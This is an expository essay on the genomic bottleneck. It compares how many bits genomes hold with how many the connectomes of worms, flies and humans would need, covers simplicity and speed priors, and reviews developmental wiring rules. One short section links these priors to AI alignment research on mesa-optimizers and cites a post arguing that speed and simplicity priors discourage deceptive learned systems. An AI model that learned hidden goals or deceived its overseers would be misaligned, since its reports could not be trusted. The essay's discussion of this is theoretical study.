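# The genomic bottleneck: does a small genome give evolved brains a simplicity prior?

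## Background: innate circuits, simplicity priors and speed priors

The genomic bottleneck is the mismatch between the information a genome can carry and the much larger amount needed to list every connection in a brain. Zador (2019) introduced the term in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, and suggested that the mismatch might benefit animals. A genome too small to list connections can pass on only general rules for making them, and those rules may work better in new circumstances than a long list fitted to old ones. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what brain science could offer AI safety, makes the stronger claim that evolution is a lossy compression algorithm, which keeps the regularities of ancestral experience and drops the detail, and that this compression is an advantage. If so, evolution favors brains with short descriptions, much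 as a scientist using Occam's razor prefers the simpler of two theories that fit the data.

### Innate and learned circuits

A genome is a long string of DNA. Each position, called a base pair, holds one of four chemical letters, so it can carry at most two bits. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 100 million base pairs, so its genome can carry at most about 200 million bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

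A brain is a network of neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. What the network does depends largely on which neurons connect and how strongly. A connectome is the full list of a brain's neurons and their connections. The worm has only 302 neurons, and its genome is easily large enough to list every connection between them. The human genome is far too small to do this for the human brain, so it has to rely on wiring rules, which are developmental instructions that fix many connections at once, such as "cells of type A connect to nearby cells of type B".

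Circuitry is innate if it develops without relying on experience, and learned if experience during the animal's life shapes it. Spiders are ready to hunt from birth and a colt walks within hours, which leaves little time for learning. Deer mice provide clearer evidence, because closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and tunnel complexity, and Zador recounts that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The difference must therefore come from the genome rather than upbringing.

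Most abilities combine innate and learned circuitry. Rats have "place cells", neurons that become active when the animal enters a particular spot, and these cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside the nest. The tendency to form a map is innate, but the rat learns the map's contents, which change whenever it enters a new environment. So a genome can pass on a way of learning as well as a finished skill.

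Zador also explains why evolution would not leave everything to learning. A species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth would outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, if both end up equally good. More of its young would survive that month, and its generations would be shorter. Learning is an advantage when it raises adult performance enough to make up for the slower start, as it does where the world changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the groves are.

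### Evolution as a search with a prior

Brains improve through two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, learning adjusts synapses within a single life. In the outer loop, evolution works across generations, and the only feedback is the number of offspring. Evolution affects synapses only indirectly. Mutation changes genomes, development turns the genomes into brains, and selection acts on how the resulting animals fare. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, built the same arrangement into artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units with adjustable connections. Their method adjusts a small set of wiring rules that generate the connection strengths, whereas ordinary training adjusts each strength directly.

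A search of this kind has a prior, which is the weighting over possible solutions that a learner or search process starts with, before data or selection. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where the final weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, only the prior distinguishes them. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses this as the starting point for a theory of prediction. Past observations are compatible with endless continuations, so a forecast needs some rule about which continuations were more likely to begin with.

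If selection stopped and mutation continued, some brains would appear often and others almost never. These frequencies are evolution's analogue of a prior. They depend on the genotype–phenotype map, the relation between possible genomes and the organisms they produce. A brain that very many genomes produce gets more weight than one that only a single genome produces. Selection is then analogous to the data. The analogy is loose because populations don't calculate Bayes' rule, and a lineage starts from its ancestors and changes in small steps, whereas an ideal Bayesian would weigh all the options at once.

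Inductive bias is the wider term for any tendency of a learning process to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, whether the tendency comes from the weight each solution starts with or from the route the process takes. Zador illustrates it by asking what comes next after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all four points and then continue to any value, such as 42. Both answers fit the data, so the preference for 10 must come from the solver.

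### Description length and the simplicity prior

Suppose a machine has to multiply any two whole numbers from 0 to 999. It could store every answer in a table. There are a million pairs, and the largest product, 998,001, fits in 20 bits, so the table takes 20 million bits. Alternatively, it could store the procedure for long multiplication, including a small table of single-digit products. Suppose, for illustration, that the procedure takes 2,000 bits and needs 40 steps per answer, while the big table needs 10. The procedure is much shorter but slower, and because both methods always give the same answers, testing the answers can't distinguish them.

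Description length puts a number on "short". It is the number of bits in the shortest code that produces an object, given a fixed decoder, and the decoder is whatever turns the code into the object. In computer science the decoder is a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and the description length of an object x goes by the name of Kolmogorov complexity:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

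Here p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, contrasts two strings of 64 digits. One can be described briefly as "01" repeated 32 times. The other is irregular and presumably has no description shorter than the string itself. This is only presumed because K is not computable. A short program proves that an object is simple, but no general method can confirm that no shorter program exists.

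By this definition, even the big multiplication table is simple. Storing all its answers takes twenty million bits, but its description length is much smaller because a program of little more than 2,000 bits can generate the table by running the procedure on every pair. The same distinction applies to brains, where the genome is the inherited code and the connectome is what that code produces. A short genome could in principle grow a large, fast circuit, with development doing the slow work once, before the animal has to act.

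The decoder matters as much as the code. The procedure shrinks to a few bits on a machine with a built-in multiply instruction, and the table takes almost no bits on a machine that already holds it in memory. Hutter cites the invariance theorem, the standard reassurance that the choice of machine matters little. It states that moving from one universal computer to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The constant is roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. It hardly matters for very long strings, but for a finite object such as a genome it can be much larger than the difference under discussion. The genome's decoder is the egg cell, its chemistry and the environment in which the embryo develops. A brain is therefore simple, in the sense that matters to evolution, if it is easy to specify to an egg, which may be quite different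 from being easy to specify in a programming language.

A simplicity prior is a prior that gives less weight to solutions with longer descriptions. The standard version makes the weight of a program proportional to

2^(−ℓ(p))

so each extra bit halves it. The formula has a natural reading. Write a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit, and the chance of hitting on one particular program of length ℓ is exactly 2^(−ℓ). If the machine has to hold its solution in full, the procedure beats the big table by a factor of 2 to the power of 19,998,000.

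A lookup table can be shorter than a general procedure, however. Single-digit numbers have only 100 products, of at most 7 bits each, so a table takes 700 bits, compared with 2,000 for the general procedure. The table is also faster. Schoolchildren likewise memorize the small table and calculate the rest.

A limit on size is weaker than a simplicity prior. By itself, a limit excludes everything above a certain length and is indifferent among the solutions below it, while the prior charges for every bit. Both appear in the work of Shuvaev and colleagues, who compress artificial networks through a small artificial "genome" G. They state their aim as minimizing

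J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀ is the error the network makes before any training of its own, H is the complexity of the genome, and γ sets how much error a bit of complexity is worth. That is a charge per bit. In practice they fixed the size of the genome and minimized the error, which is a limit. Real genomes could work either way, and pointing out that they are small does not settle which.

### Running time and the speed prior

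The simplicity prior ignores how long a program runs. Leonid Levin's measure adds a charge for time:

Kt(x) = min over p of { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) }

where t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to produce x. In plain terms, every doubling of the running time costs as much as one more bit of program. One attraction is that Kt, unlike K, is computable, because a search can abandon a program once its time has cost too much.

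Levin's measure penalizes running time only mildly. For a single multiplication, the procedure scores about 2,005 bits and the table about 20,000,003. The procedure takes four times as long as the table, which makes its time penalty two bits larger. Its running time would have to double nearly twenty million times before the table scored lower. The penalty becomes substantial only for programs that work through astronomically many possibilities.

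Schmidhuber's speed prior starts from a postulate about resources: the total weight of all the things that no method can compute within time t should be at most proportional to 1/t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that, up to a constant factor, the resulting prior is

S(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

with the sum running over all programs p that produce x. Each program adds weight to its output, and it adds half as much if it takes twice as long and a quarter as much if it is one bit longer.

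Despite its name, the speed prior penalizes length more heavily than the simplicity prior does. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant with 2^(−ℓ(p)) in the numerator, which makes a program's weight 2 raised to minus its Levin cost, and proved that it also meets Schmidhuber's postulate. Both versions give the multiplication procedure vastly more weight than the big table. Speed matters more than length only in the long run. When a program has to keep producing output forever, its length stays fixed while its running time grows, so eventually only the fastest programs keep any noticeable weight.

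Writers on AI tend to use the term "speed prior" more loosely, for any prior that gives less weight to solutions that take longer to compute. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post about neural networks, counts the steps a trained network needs on an average input, treats description length as a separate penalty, and raises the question of how the two might be weighed against each other. A lookup table does best on steps alone, and the post cites lookup tables as fast but long to describe. The looser sense suits brains better, because nobody knows how strongly evolution penalizes an extra bit of genome relative to an extra millisecond of thought.

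Speed may not belong in the prior at all. In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems aim at, a reader argued that if slowness counts against a way of thinking only because it leads to lower reward, then it is a matter of selection. The reply was that this is true in some cases, but that the number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can take in sequence, whatever the reward. The same distinction applies to animals. A mouse that reacts too slowly to a swooping hawk leaves fewer offspring, which is selection on running time. A prior on running time would have to make slow circuits rarer before selection acted on them.

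### Why the bias matters

Much of the interest in these priors comes from people who study what goals AI systems will end up with. Training can produce any of several equally successful minds. *The behavioral selection model*, for instance, describes systems with different motives that would all earn the highest scores. The bias of the training process helps determine which mind results. Evolution is the only undisputed case of a search process that has produced general intelligence, so its bias is an obvious comparison.

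The comparison often centers on the mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the word in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They offered humans as an example but cautioned that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people plan and search in pursuit of other goals, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time works against them. As in the multiplication example, a search procedure takes less space to describe than a huge list of ready-made answers, but it has to redo its work each time.

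The question about the genomic bottleneck has three parts. Does evolution favor brains with a short description length? Does it also favor brains with a short running time? And does gradient descent, which trains artificial networks by adjusting each connection strength in the direction that reduces error, have the same biases?

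## How many bits a genome holds and how many a brain would need

The neuroscientists Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin compared the size of the genome with the wiring of the brain before Zador did, in their part of DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues (2016), *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”*. An embryo has about one gigabyte of genetic information to build a whole animal. By their estimate, a full record of one human brain's connections over a lifetime would fill about ten trillion gigabytes. They concluded that most of this record would be redundant.

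How large the mismatch is depends on the animal, and in some animals there is none.

### Worm, fly and human

Two simple ways to write down a wiring diagram are a table and a list. The table has a row and a column for every neuron and a yes or no in each cell, so N neurons take N² bits. The list contains each neuron's targets. Naming one neuron out of N takes log₂ N bits, so the list is shorter than the table when most pairs of neurons have no connection, as in any large brain.

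The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for each possible connection takes 302 × 302 = 91,204 bits. A list of its roughly 7,000 synapses takes about 58,000 bits, since naming one of 302 neurons takes a little over 8 bits. The worm's genome can hold 200 million bits, enough for the table more than 2,000 times over. Recording the strength of each connection would enlarge the table by only a small factor, so it would still fit. Zador adds that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, which is what a lookup table in the genome would produce. But consistent rules would also produce consistent wiring, so neither the similar wiring nor the room for a table proves that the worm uses one.

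In the fruit fly the two numbers are close. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them in the brain of one adult female. The fly's genome has roughly 180 million base pairs, so it can hold about 360 million bits. A table for that many neurons would take 19.4 billion bits, over 50 times the genome's capacity. Naming one neuron out of 139,255 takes 17.1 bits, so a list of every synapse would take about 930 million bits, or 2.6 times the genome's capacity.

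That list can shrink further, because two connected neurons in the fly usually share several synapses and the target can be listed just once. Dorkenwald and colleagues counted 2,700,513 connections of at least five synapses. Naming their targets takes 46 million bits. Recording the number of synapses in each connection (the largest has more than 2,400) takes another 12 bits per connection. That brings the total to about 79 million bits, so the genome could hold the list four times.

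A good reason to prefer the shorter list is that the strong connections mostly agreed when researchers compared this brain with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. A genome might plausibly specify these connections. The mushroom body, which flies need for learning and remembering smells, varies a lot from fly to fly, and some of its wiring looks close to random. On the other hand, the whole brain has around 130 million synapses, and the map assigns fewer than half of them to a pair of neurons. The genome could hold a rough wiring list, but the list would use up a large share of its capacity, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the fly.

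The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and can hold 6 billion bits, or three quarters of a gigabyte. (People carry two copies, but these are nearly identical, so the second adds little.) Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses, and naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

(3.7 × 10¹⁵) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10⁵

The list is therefore about 600,000 times too long. Zador's paper puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, a factor of at least a million. That is slightly too high by the paper's own figures, though dividing by the number of base pairs instead of bits would give 1.2 million. Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and get five to six orders of magnitude, a range that includes 600,000.

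| | Worm | Fruit fly | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 139,255 | about 10¹¹ |
| Most the genome can hold (bits) | 2 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁹ |
| List of targets (bits) | 5.8 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁷ (strong connections) to 9.3 × 10⁸ (every mapped synapse) | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| List divided by genome | 0.0003 | 0.13 to 2.6 | 600,000 |

From worm to human the genome grows thirtyfold and the list grows more than 60-billionfold.

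The human figure is a rough estimate. The order in which a neuron's 1,000 targets are listed doesn't matter, so a code that ignored order could save about 8.5 of the 37 bits per synapse. Recording the strength of each synapse would add a few bits. Zador leaves strengths out, partly because synapses are noisy and may not have very precise strengths.

Other published estimates differ far more, mainly because they measure different things. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how much brain organization people can have in common, allows one bit per synapse and gets 10¹⁴ bits. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) uses a full table of 10¹¹ by 10¹¹ neurons and gets 10²² bits, but nearly every entry in that table would be "no connection". The lower of these figures is about 17,000 times what the human genome can hold, even before subtracting the large part of the genome that probably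 has no function. A full list of the human brain's connections would not fit in the genome under any reasonable assumptions.

### What the count proves

A genome of G bits can take at most 2^G different forms. Hold the decoder and the environment fixed, leave chance aside, and each form produces one innate brain. Evolution can therefore choose among at most 2^G innate brains. If a wiring diagram takes B bits to list, there are about 2^B possible diagrams, and the share of them within reach of any genome is at most

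2^G / 2^B = 2^(G − B)

For humans, G is 6 × 10⁹ bits and B is 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Subtracting G from B hardly changes it, so the share of wiring diagrams that a genome could produce is about 2 to the power of minus 3.7 × 10¹⁵. There is essentially no chance that any human-sized genome could produce a human-sized wiring diagram drawn at random.

Given the decoder, the genome describes every innate brain in at most G bits. Innate human wiring therefore has to be simple in the sense that its description is at least 600,000 times shorter than that of a typical wiring diagram of the same size. But this only limits the description's length, which by itself is weaker than a simplicity prior.

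For the worm, the same count doesn't rule out any wiring diagram, because there are far more possible worm genomes than worm wiring diagrams. There may still be diagrams that no genome produces, since many genomes can produce the same worm and development may be unable to produce certain circuits.

The count also doesn't measure how regular a real brain is, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Douglas and Martin infer that the brain must be far simpler than its list of connections suggests. *Lost in translation* infers that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone, because the genome has no room to specify it. The count alone doesn't support the second conclusion. Zador gives the example of a nervous system in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbors. A single rule would specify it at any size, and every individual could have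 the same wiring. To show that people's brains must differ, one would also have to show that the wiring is too irregular for rules to generate.

Douglas and Martin's inference also has a gap. Drawing on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on data compression, they rely on the principle that an object can't be more complex than the program and data that produce it. But the data that produce an adult brain include decades of experience, none of which was in the embryo.

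The 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits describe one particular adult's brain, which evolution never had to specify. Some of those bits repeat patterns that a short rule could regenerate, some record what the person has learned, and others record accidents of growth. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that development varies even among genetically identical animals raised in effectively identical conditions. A genome doesn't have to encode these accidents, as long as the animal works however they turn out.

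*Constructive connectomics*, a paper on how growing nerve fibers find their targets, puts the size of a plain table of the mouse connectome at roughly 10 terabytes. The genome has to specify much less than that, because brains grow by cell division, which leaves related cells near one another and rules out most of the possible tables of that size. Nobody has a good estimate of how much less.

### The dispute over the decoder

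The 2^G argument assumes a fixed decoder and a fixed environment. A critic can object that this leaves out most of what builds a brain, and that the egg, the chemistry of proteins or the outside world could supply whatever information the genome lacks.

In August 2010 this objection led to a public quarrel. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had argued in a talk that the brain's design is in the genome and that the genome is small. He estimated that lossless compression would reduce the genome's 6 billion bits to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, and those 25 million bytes came to about a million lines of code. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the developmental biologist P. Z. Myers called the premise false. He argued that the genome is only the data, and that the program is development, in which hundreds of billions of cells respond to one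 another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids. Its effect depends on the other proteins it interacts with, and biologists had to discover that by experiment because they couldn't infer it from the sequence alone.

Kurzweil replied that he had claimed only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment, not that it offers a route to reverse-engineering the brain. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, rejected this as well. He argued that the initial amount of information doesn't limit the result if later interactions keep adding more, just as the number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't imply that all the software ever written for it must be simple. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post about the exchange, mostly sided with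 Myers, arguing that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself, and the language areas need exposure to language.

Much of the quarrel goes away once it is clear what each side takes for granted. Conditional description length, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest code that produces x on a machine that already has y. Let D be the decoder, and let E be everything that reaches the developing brain from outside, together with the chance events of growth. Then, up to small constants,

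K(brain | D, E) ≤ G

K(brain) ≤ G + K(D) + K(E)

Kurzweil's limit holds when the decoder and the environment are taken as given. Myers is right that the total can be far larger when they have to be specified too. A program that grows a brain in a computer must include the decoder and the relevant chemistry, which Kurzweil's million lines of code left out. Evolution works with chemistry that already exists, so the right measure for asking which brains it favors is the information needed given the decoder and the environment, and the genome does cap that amount.

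The processor comparison works for an adult human but not for a newborn spider. Software can be more complex than the chip because people write it and load it from outside, so it belongs to E in the formula. A spider doesn't get its hunting instructions that way. Myers also objected to Kurzweil's claim that the brain consists largely of repeated modules, arguing that each neuron in the cortex is as unique as a snowflake and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. That may well be true, but then the differences come from experience or chance, and the limit on what the genome specifies still applies.

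Whether an input is informative or merely necessary also matters. A computer needs electricity to run, but the electricity doesn't determine what it computes. Similarly, a brain may need gravity and daylight to develop properly but get only a little of its design from them, because they are much the same for every member of a species.

### Where extra design could come from

The egg is the most obvious place to look for design outside the genome. It contains proteins that start reading the DNA, and chemical marks on the DNA that determine which stretches can be read. A frog's genome presumably couldn't produce a frog in a hen's egg, so the egg has to suit the genome. But Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's genome directed how those proteins and marks were made, so counting them as a separate source of design would mostly count the same DNA twice. To hold many bits of its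 own, the egg would need features that don't depend on DNA, that pass accurately from mother to offspring, and that can vary so that selection can act on them.

Some biologists resist giving the genome special status. Mitchell and Cheney describe a school called Developmental Systems Theory, which treats DNA as one inherited resource among several, alongside the cell and its surroundings. They find this view too vague to build a theory on. It is compatible with the inequality above, which only limits how many different brains changes to the genome can produce while everything else stays the same, whether or not genes matter more than cells.

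Chemistry is a more interesting candidate because it acts on a genome in such complicated ways. Proteins fold, bind and switch genes on and off, and the result can look far richer than the original sequence. Some writers on internet forums have argued from this that the information in the genome can't limit the complexity of the organism. The usual reply is that a complicated decoding process doesn't produce useful design by itself, and a little arithmetic shows why.

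Suppose that only one wiring diagram in 2^s does what an animal needs, and that chemistry turns genomes into diagrams with no regard for usefulness. Of the 2^G possible genomes, about

2^G × 2^(−s) = 2^(G − s)

will then produce a working brain. If s is 100 bits larger than G, the expected number is 2^(−100), so almost certainly no genome works. Making the chemistry more complicated changes which diagrams come out, but it doesn't raise this number. A video game can generate a huge landscape from a short seed in the same way, yet a player who wants a particular castle on a particular hill will have to try a great many seeds.

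This s is much smaller than the length of the wiring list, because countless different wiring diagrams would serve an animal equally well and s covers only the features of the wiring that the animal needs.

The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that chemistry is no more likely to produce useful wiring than useless wiring. Molecules spread out from a source and thin with distance, and cells stick to some neighbors and avoid others. Mitchell and Cheney stress that the genome doesn't have to encode these processes and only has to steer them. If brains benefit from smooth maps and from connections between neighbors, physics provides part of the design without using any of the genome's bits. It can't do the same for arbitrary links. For example, when a mammal is starving, its brain cuts back on burning fuel for warmth. Nothing about proteins makes that link more likely than a useless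 one from hunger to goosebumps, so the genome has to use some bits to specify it.

The environment really can supply design, because it contains information about the things a brain has to deal with. The saving is

K(brain) − K(brain | E)

which is large when the contents of the brain resemble the contents of the world. Defenders of this idea, again mostly on forums, compare the genome to a short program that can call on an enormous library. If children attend to whatever their parents point at, and parents reliably point at bears, every child will acquire the concept of a bear without any gene describing one. The genome could also specify operations on circuits that experience has already filled in, such as copying what one region has learned into another. A few bits could then produce a very detailed result. The trick works only for detail that the world already contains. A random string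 that appears nowhere outside the brain would cost as much as before.

In any one environment, a genome of G bits can still select one of at most 2^G outcomes, although each outcome may contain far more than G bits of detail.

Learning also requires relevant experience. A newborn spider has never encountered prey, so whatever is specific to its hunting circuits has to come from the genome, with help only from the structure that chemistry and growth provide anyway.

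## How short developmental rules wire large circuits

Biologists know several kinds of wiring rule that can let a small genome determine many connections. These rules differ in how much information the genome has to store and in which features of real brains they fail to explain.

### Distance and repetition

The simplest wiring rule, which connects each neuron to its nearest neighbors, takes very few bits, but Zador remarks that a nervous system wired as a plain grid would probably not be very interesting. Closeness alone also can't explain how real neurons connect. *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes That Mediate Synaptic Connectivity* (Baruch, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2008) points out that a typical neuron in the worm *C. elegans* forms synapses with only about half of the neurons within its reach, and that it is much the same half in every worm.

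A looser version makes connections less likely between cells that are farther apart. An axon, the long fiber that carries a neuron's signals, could follow this rule by wandering at random and connecting with some fixed probability to each cell it meets. According to *Constructive connectomics*, this closely reproduces the lengths of real axons but can't explain why axons take similar routes in different individuals. For the routes to match, all the animals would have to inherit the same sequence of random choices, so the genome would need to store that sequence or a way of regenerating it.

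The genome also saves space by specifying a small circuit once, which development then builds many times. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the mammalian cortex consists of copies of one basic circuit, and Zador supports this by noting that the areas for vision and hearing have quite similar wiring. Suppose a module has 1,000 neurons, each with 100 targets inside the module. Naming a target takes 10 bits, so specifying the module takes a million bits. Listing a million copies separately would take a trillion bits, but storing the module once along with the number of copies would add only about 20 bits to the original million. Repetition alone doesn't explain how the modules connect to one another, or why each area of cortex has its own peculiarities.

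### Matching molecules

Axons that grow over long distances need some way to find their targets. In 1963 the neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed that neurons carry chemical tags and connect to cells with matching tags, an idea known as the chemoaffinity theory. It grew out of experiments on fish and amphibians in which he rotated an animal's eye, cut the optic nerve and let it grow back. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* recounts that the animals then saw the world upside down indefinitely, and that neither experience nor training corrected this. The axons had returned to roughly their old targets, even though these connections now gave the animal false information.

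Gradients of a few proteins can guide axons to their places without a separate tag for every neuron, which would use up a lot of genome. In the retina, the amount of proteins called Eph receptors changes gradually from cell to cell. Partner proteins called ephrins form similar gradients across the brain region that receives the optic nerve. The amount of receptor on a retinal axon determines the ephrin level at which the axon settles. One receptor–ephrin pair orders the map from the nose side of the retina to the temple side, and another orders it from top to bottom. The genome stores the genes for these proteins and the DNA that controls where cells make them, and the same gradients can arrange a thousand axons or a million.

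The resulting map is approximate, since these molecules provide only coarse targeting, according to *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain*. Most of the evidence for this kind of guidance also comes from fairly simple sensory circuits. Koike, Nakae and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven framework linking the connectome to spatial gene expression gradients*, looked for matching gradients across the whole mouse brain. Using 2,213 long-range connections among 213 regions and the activity of 763 genes in each region, they searched for pairs of gene combinations in which the level of one where a connection starts predicts the level of the other where it ends. They found five main pairs of gradients, which also matched across connections left out of the search. One pair closely resembled the distributions of an Eph receptor and an ephrin, although the search was not designed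 to find them. But the gene data came from adult mice, whose brains had finished most of their wiring, so the gradients may be traces of the original guidance or consequences of the finished circuits.

Tags can also work in combination. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* describes a model in which every neuron has a label of binary digits, each standing for a gene that is on or off. With five digits there are 32 possible neurons. One rule might connect every neuron whose label starts with 101 to every neuron whose label starts with 110. Each group has four neurons, so the rule makes 16 connections. Writing the rule takes about 16 bits, because each of the ten positions in its two patterns can be 0, 1 or "either", whereas listing the 16 targets takes 80 bits. With 20-digit labels there are about a million neurons, and the same rule takes 63 bits and makes 17 billion connections.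 But each rule connects every neuron in one group to every neuron in the other, so finer patterns need more rules, and a completely irregular wiring diagram would need about as many rules as connections.

### Random labels

The branches of a neuron have to spread out without tangling, but they also have to cross the branches of other neurons. That requires each neuron to distinguish its own branches from everyone else's, which seems to call for a unique name for every cell. Insects manage it with a single gene, Dscam1. In the fruit fly, the part of the gene that encodes the outer end of the protein includes three sets of interchangeable segments, with 12, 48 and 33 alternatives. A cell uses one segment from each set, so the number of possible versions is

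12 × 48 × 33 = 19,008

Each neuron makes roughly 10 to 50 of these protein versions, largely at random, and each version binds strongly only to copies of itself. When two branches of the same neuron touch, their proteins bind and the branches move apart. Branches of different neurons rarely share enough versions to do this. Because chance gives each neuron its identity, the genome only has to encode the selection process. Vertebrates use randomly chosen surface proteins for the same purpose, according to the review *May the Odds Be Ever in Your Favor*.

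As a rough calculation, if each neuron makes 20 of the 19,008 versions and all are equally likely, two neurons will have an average of 400/19,008, or about 0.02, versions in common. With 2,000 versions available the average rises to 0.2, and with 396 it reaches about 1. In *A systematic CRISPR screen reveals redundant and specific roles for Dscam1 isoform diversity*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested how many versions are needed by deleting segments from the gene, which left flies with between 396 and 18,612 possible versions. Branches of the same neuron still avoided one another in all of the flies. Branches of different neurons crossed normally in flies with 1,188 versions or more, but wrongly avoided one another in flies with 396 or 576. From the results across the full range, Dong and colleagues estimate that about 2,000 versions are enough, and it made little difference which ones.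 *The modern expansion of Dscam1 isoform diversity in Drosophila* reports that earlier work had put the threshold at 5,000.

Random choice among versions doesn't explain everything the gene does. Axons in the fly's mushroom body and axons of touch-sensitive neurons needed up to 10,000 versions to grow normally, and it often mattered which segments remained. Some versions apparently have specific functions, so their sequences carry information that would be unnecessary if they served only as random labels.

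### Guidance by family tree

An axon crossing the brain may need a long series of gradients and labels to guide it, and development has to produce them. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that ordinary cell division provides both the addresses and the routes axons take to reach them. When a cell divides, its daughters inherit its pattern of gene activity with some changes, and they usually stay close together. After many divisions, the brain consists of regions nested inside larger regions. Each region descends from one or a few ancestral cells, and its cells retain a trace of that ancestral gene activity.

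An axon could use these traces by running part of its cell's development in reverse. Its tip would first grow toward tissue that resembles the cell's parent, then toward tissue that resembles the grandparent, moving into larger and larger regions. At some ancestor it would switch to another branch of the lineage and follow the descendants down to a particular group of cells. If several branches were within reach, the axon would split. The genome already has to store the program by which cells specialize, so it would not need to store each route separately.

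The paper tested the idea on measurements of about 2,000 genes in small cubes of mouse brain, from embryos at 11.5 days to mice 56 days after birth. A program repeatedly divided the cubes into two groups using only their gene activity, not their locations. The groups formed continuous, nested regions of the brain, and about 50 randomly chosen genes were enough to reveal them. When the researchers shuffled the measurements, the regions disappeared. Simulated axons that followed the proposed procedure reached targets up to 10 millimeters away, but in the shuffled data they got no further than one or two cubes.

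This shows that a usable map exists, though real axons may not follow it. The researchers had no record of the cell divisions, so they inferred the family tree from the gene measurements. Their simulation used the brain of a 28-day-old mouse, although the basic wiring forms before birth. They compared the simulated connections with known anatomy only in broad outline. Nobody has systematically checked whether axon tips return to ancestral patterns of gene activity. Even in the model, a route works only where neighboring branches of the family tree also lie next to each other in the brain.

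### Neural activity

Once axons have arrived in roughly the right place, electrical activity can refine their connections. Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of activity spread across its retina, so cells that are close together tend to fire together. If synapses grow stronger when the cells on both sides fire at the same time, and the brain prunes the weaker ones, the brain's map of the retina becomes sharper. The genome stores the learning rule, and the layout of the retina supplies the information about which cells are neighbors.

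This kind of rule may not be general. *Flowers and weeds*, an article about pruning in the visual system, notes that the rules appear to differ between brain regions and that areas of cortex differ in how many connections they grow and prune. If so, the genome has to store several rules and where each one applies. Sperry's experiments on animals with rotated eyes also showed that activity can't always override chemical tags.

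Researchers have studied how activity and chemistry combine in mice with an extra Eph receptor in some of their retinal cells. Mice with two copies of the altered gene have two maps of the visual field instead of one. Mice with a single copy seemed to have one map, two maps or a mixture, and some researchers inferred that chemistry and activity were competing, with an unstable outcome. *Reanalysis of EphA3 Knock-In Double Maps in Mouse* reconstructed the complete maps from the same data and found varied double maps in both groups. A model in which the amount of extra receptor differs from mouse to mouse reproduced these maps. The variation may therefore start in the retina, before activity refines the maps.

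### Replacing neurons with cell types

Most of these rules apply to groups of cells, so one way to estimate how much they save is to replace a table of neurons with a table of cell types. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, sorted 131,811 of the fly's 139,255 neurons into 8,453 types. With one bit for each possible connection, the two tables take

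131,811² ≈ 17.4 billion bits

8,453² ≈ 71.5 million bits

Recording how many cells each type has takes at most another 14 bits per type, or about 100,000 bits in total. The table of types is 243 times smaller than the table of neurons, a saving of 17.3 billion bits. The fly's genome could hold five copies of the table of types.

That comparison overstates how much cell types shorten the description, because almost every entry in the table of neurons is "no connection". A list of the strong connections between individual neurons takes only 46 million bits, less than the table of types. But types shorten lists too. Schlegel and colleagues examined 572,980 connections between types that they could match across brains, and about 16% of these connections have more than ten synapses. With 3,643 matched types, naming a target takes about 12 bits, so a list of these strong connections takes only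 1.1 million bits. The matched types account for about half of the synapses in the central brain.

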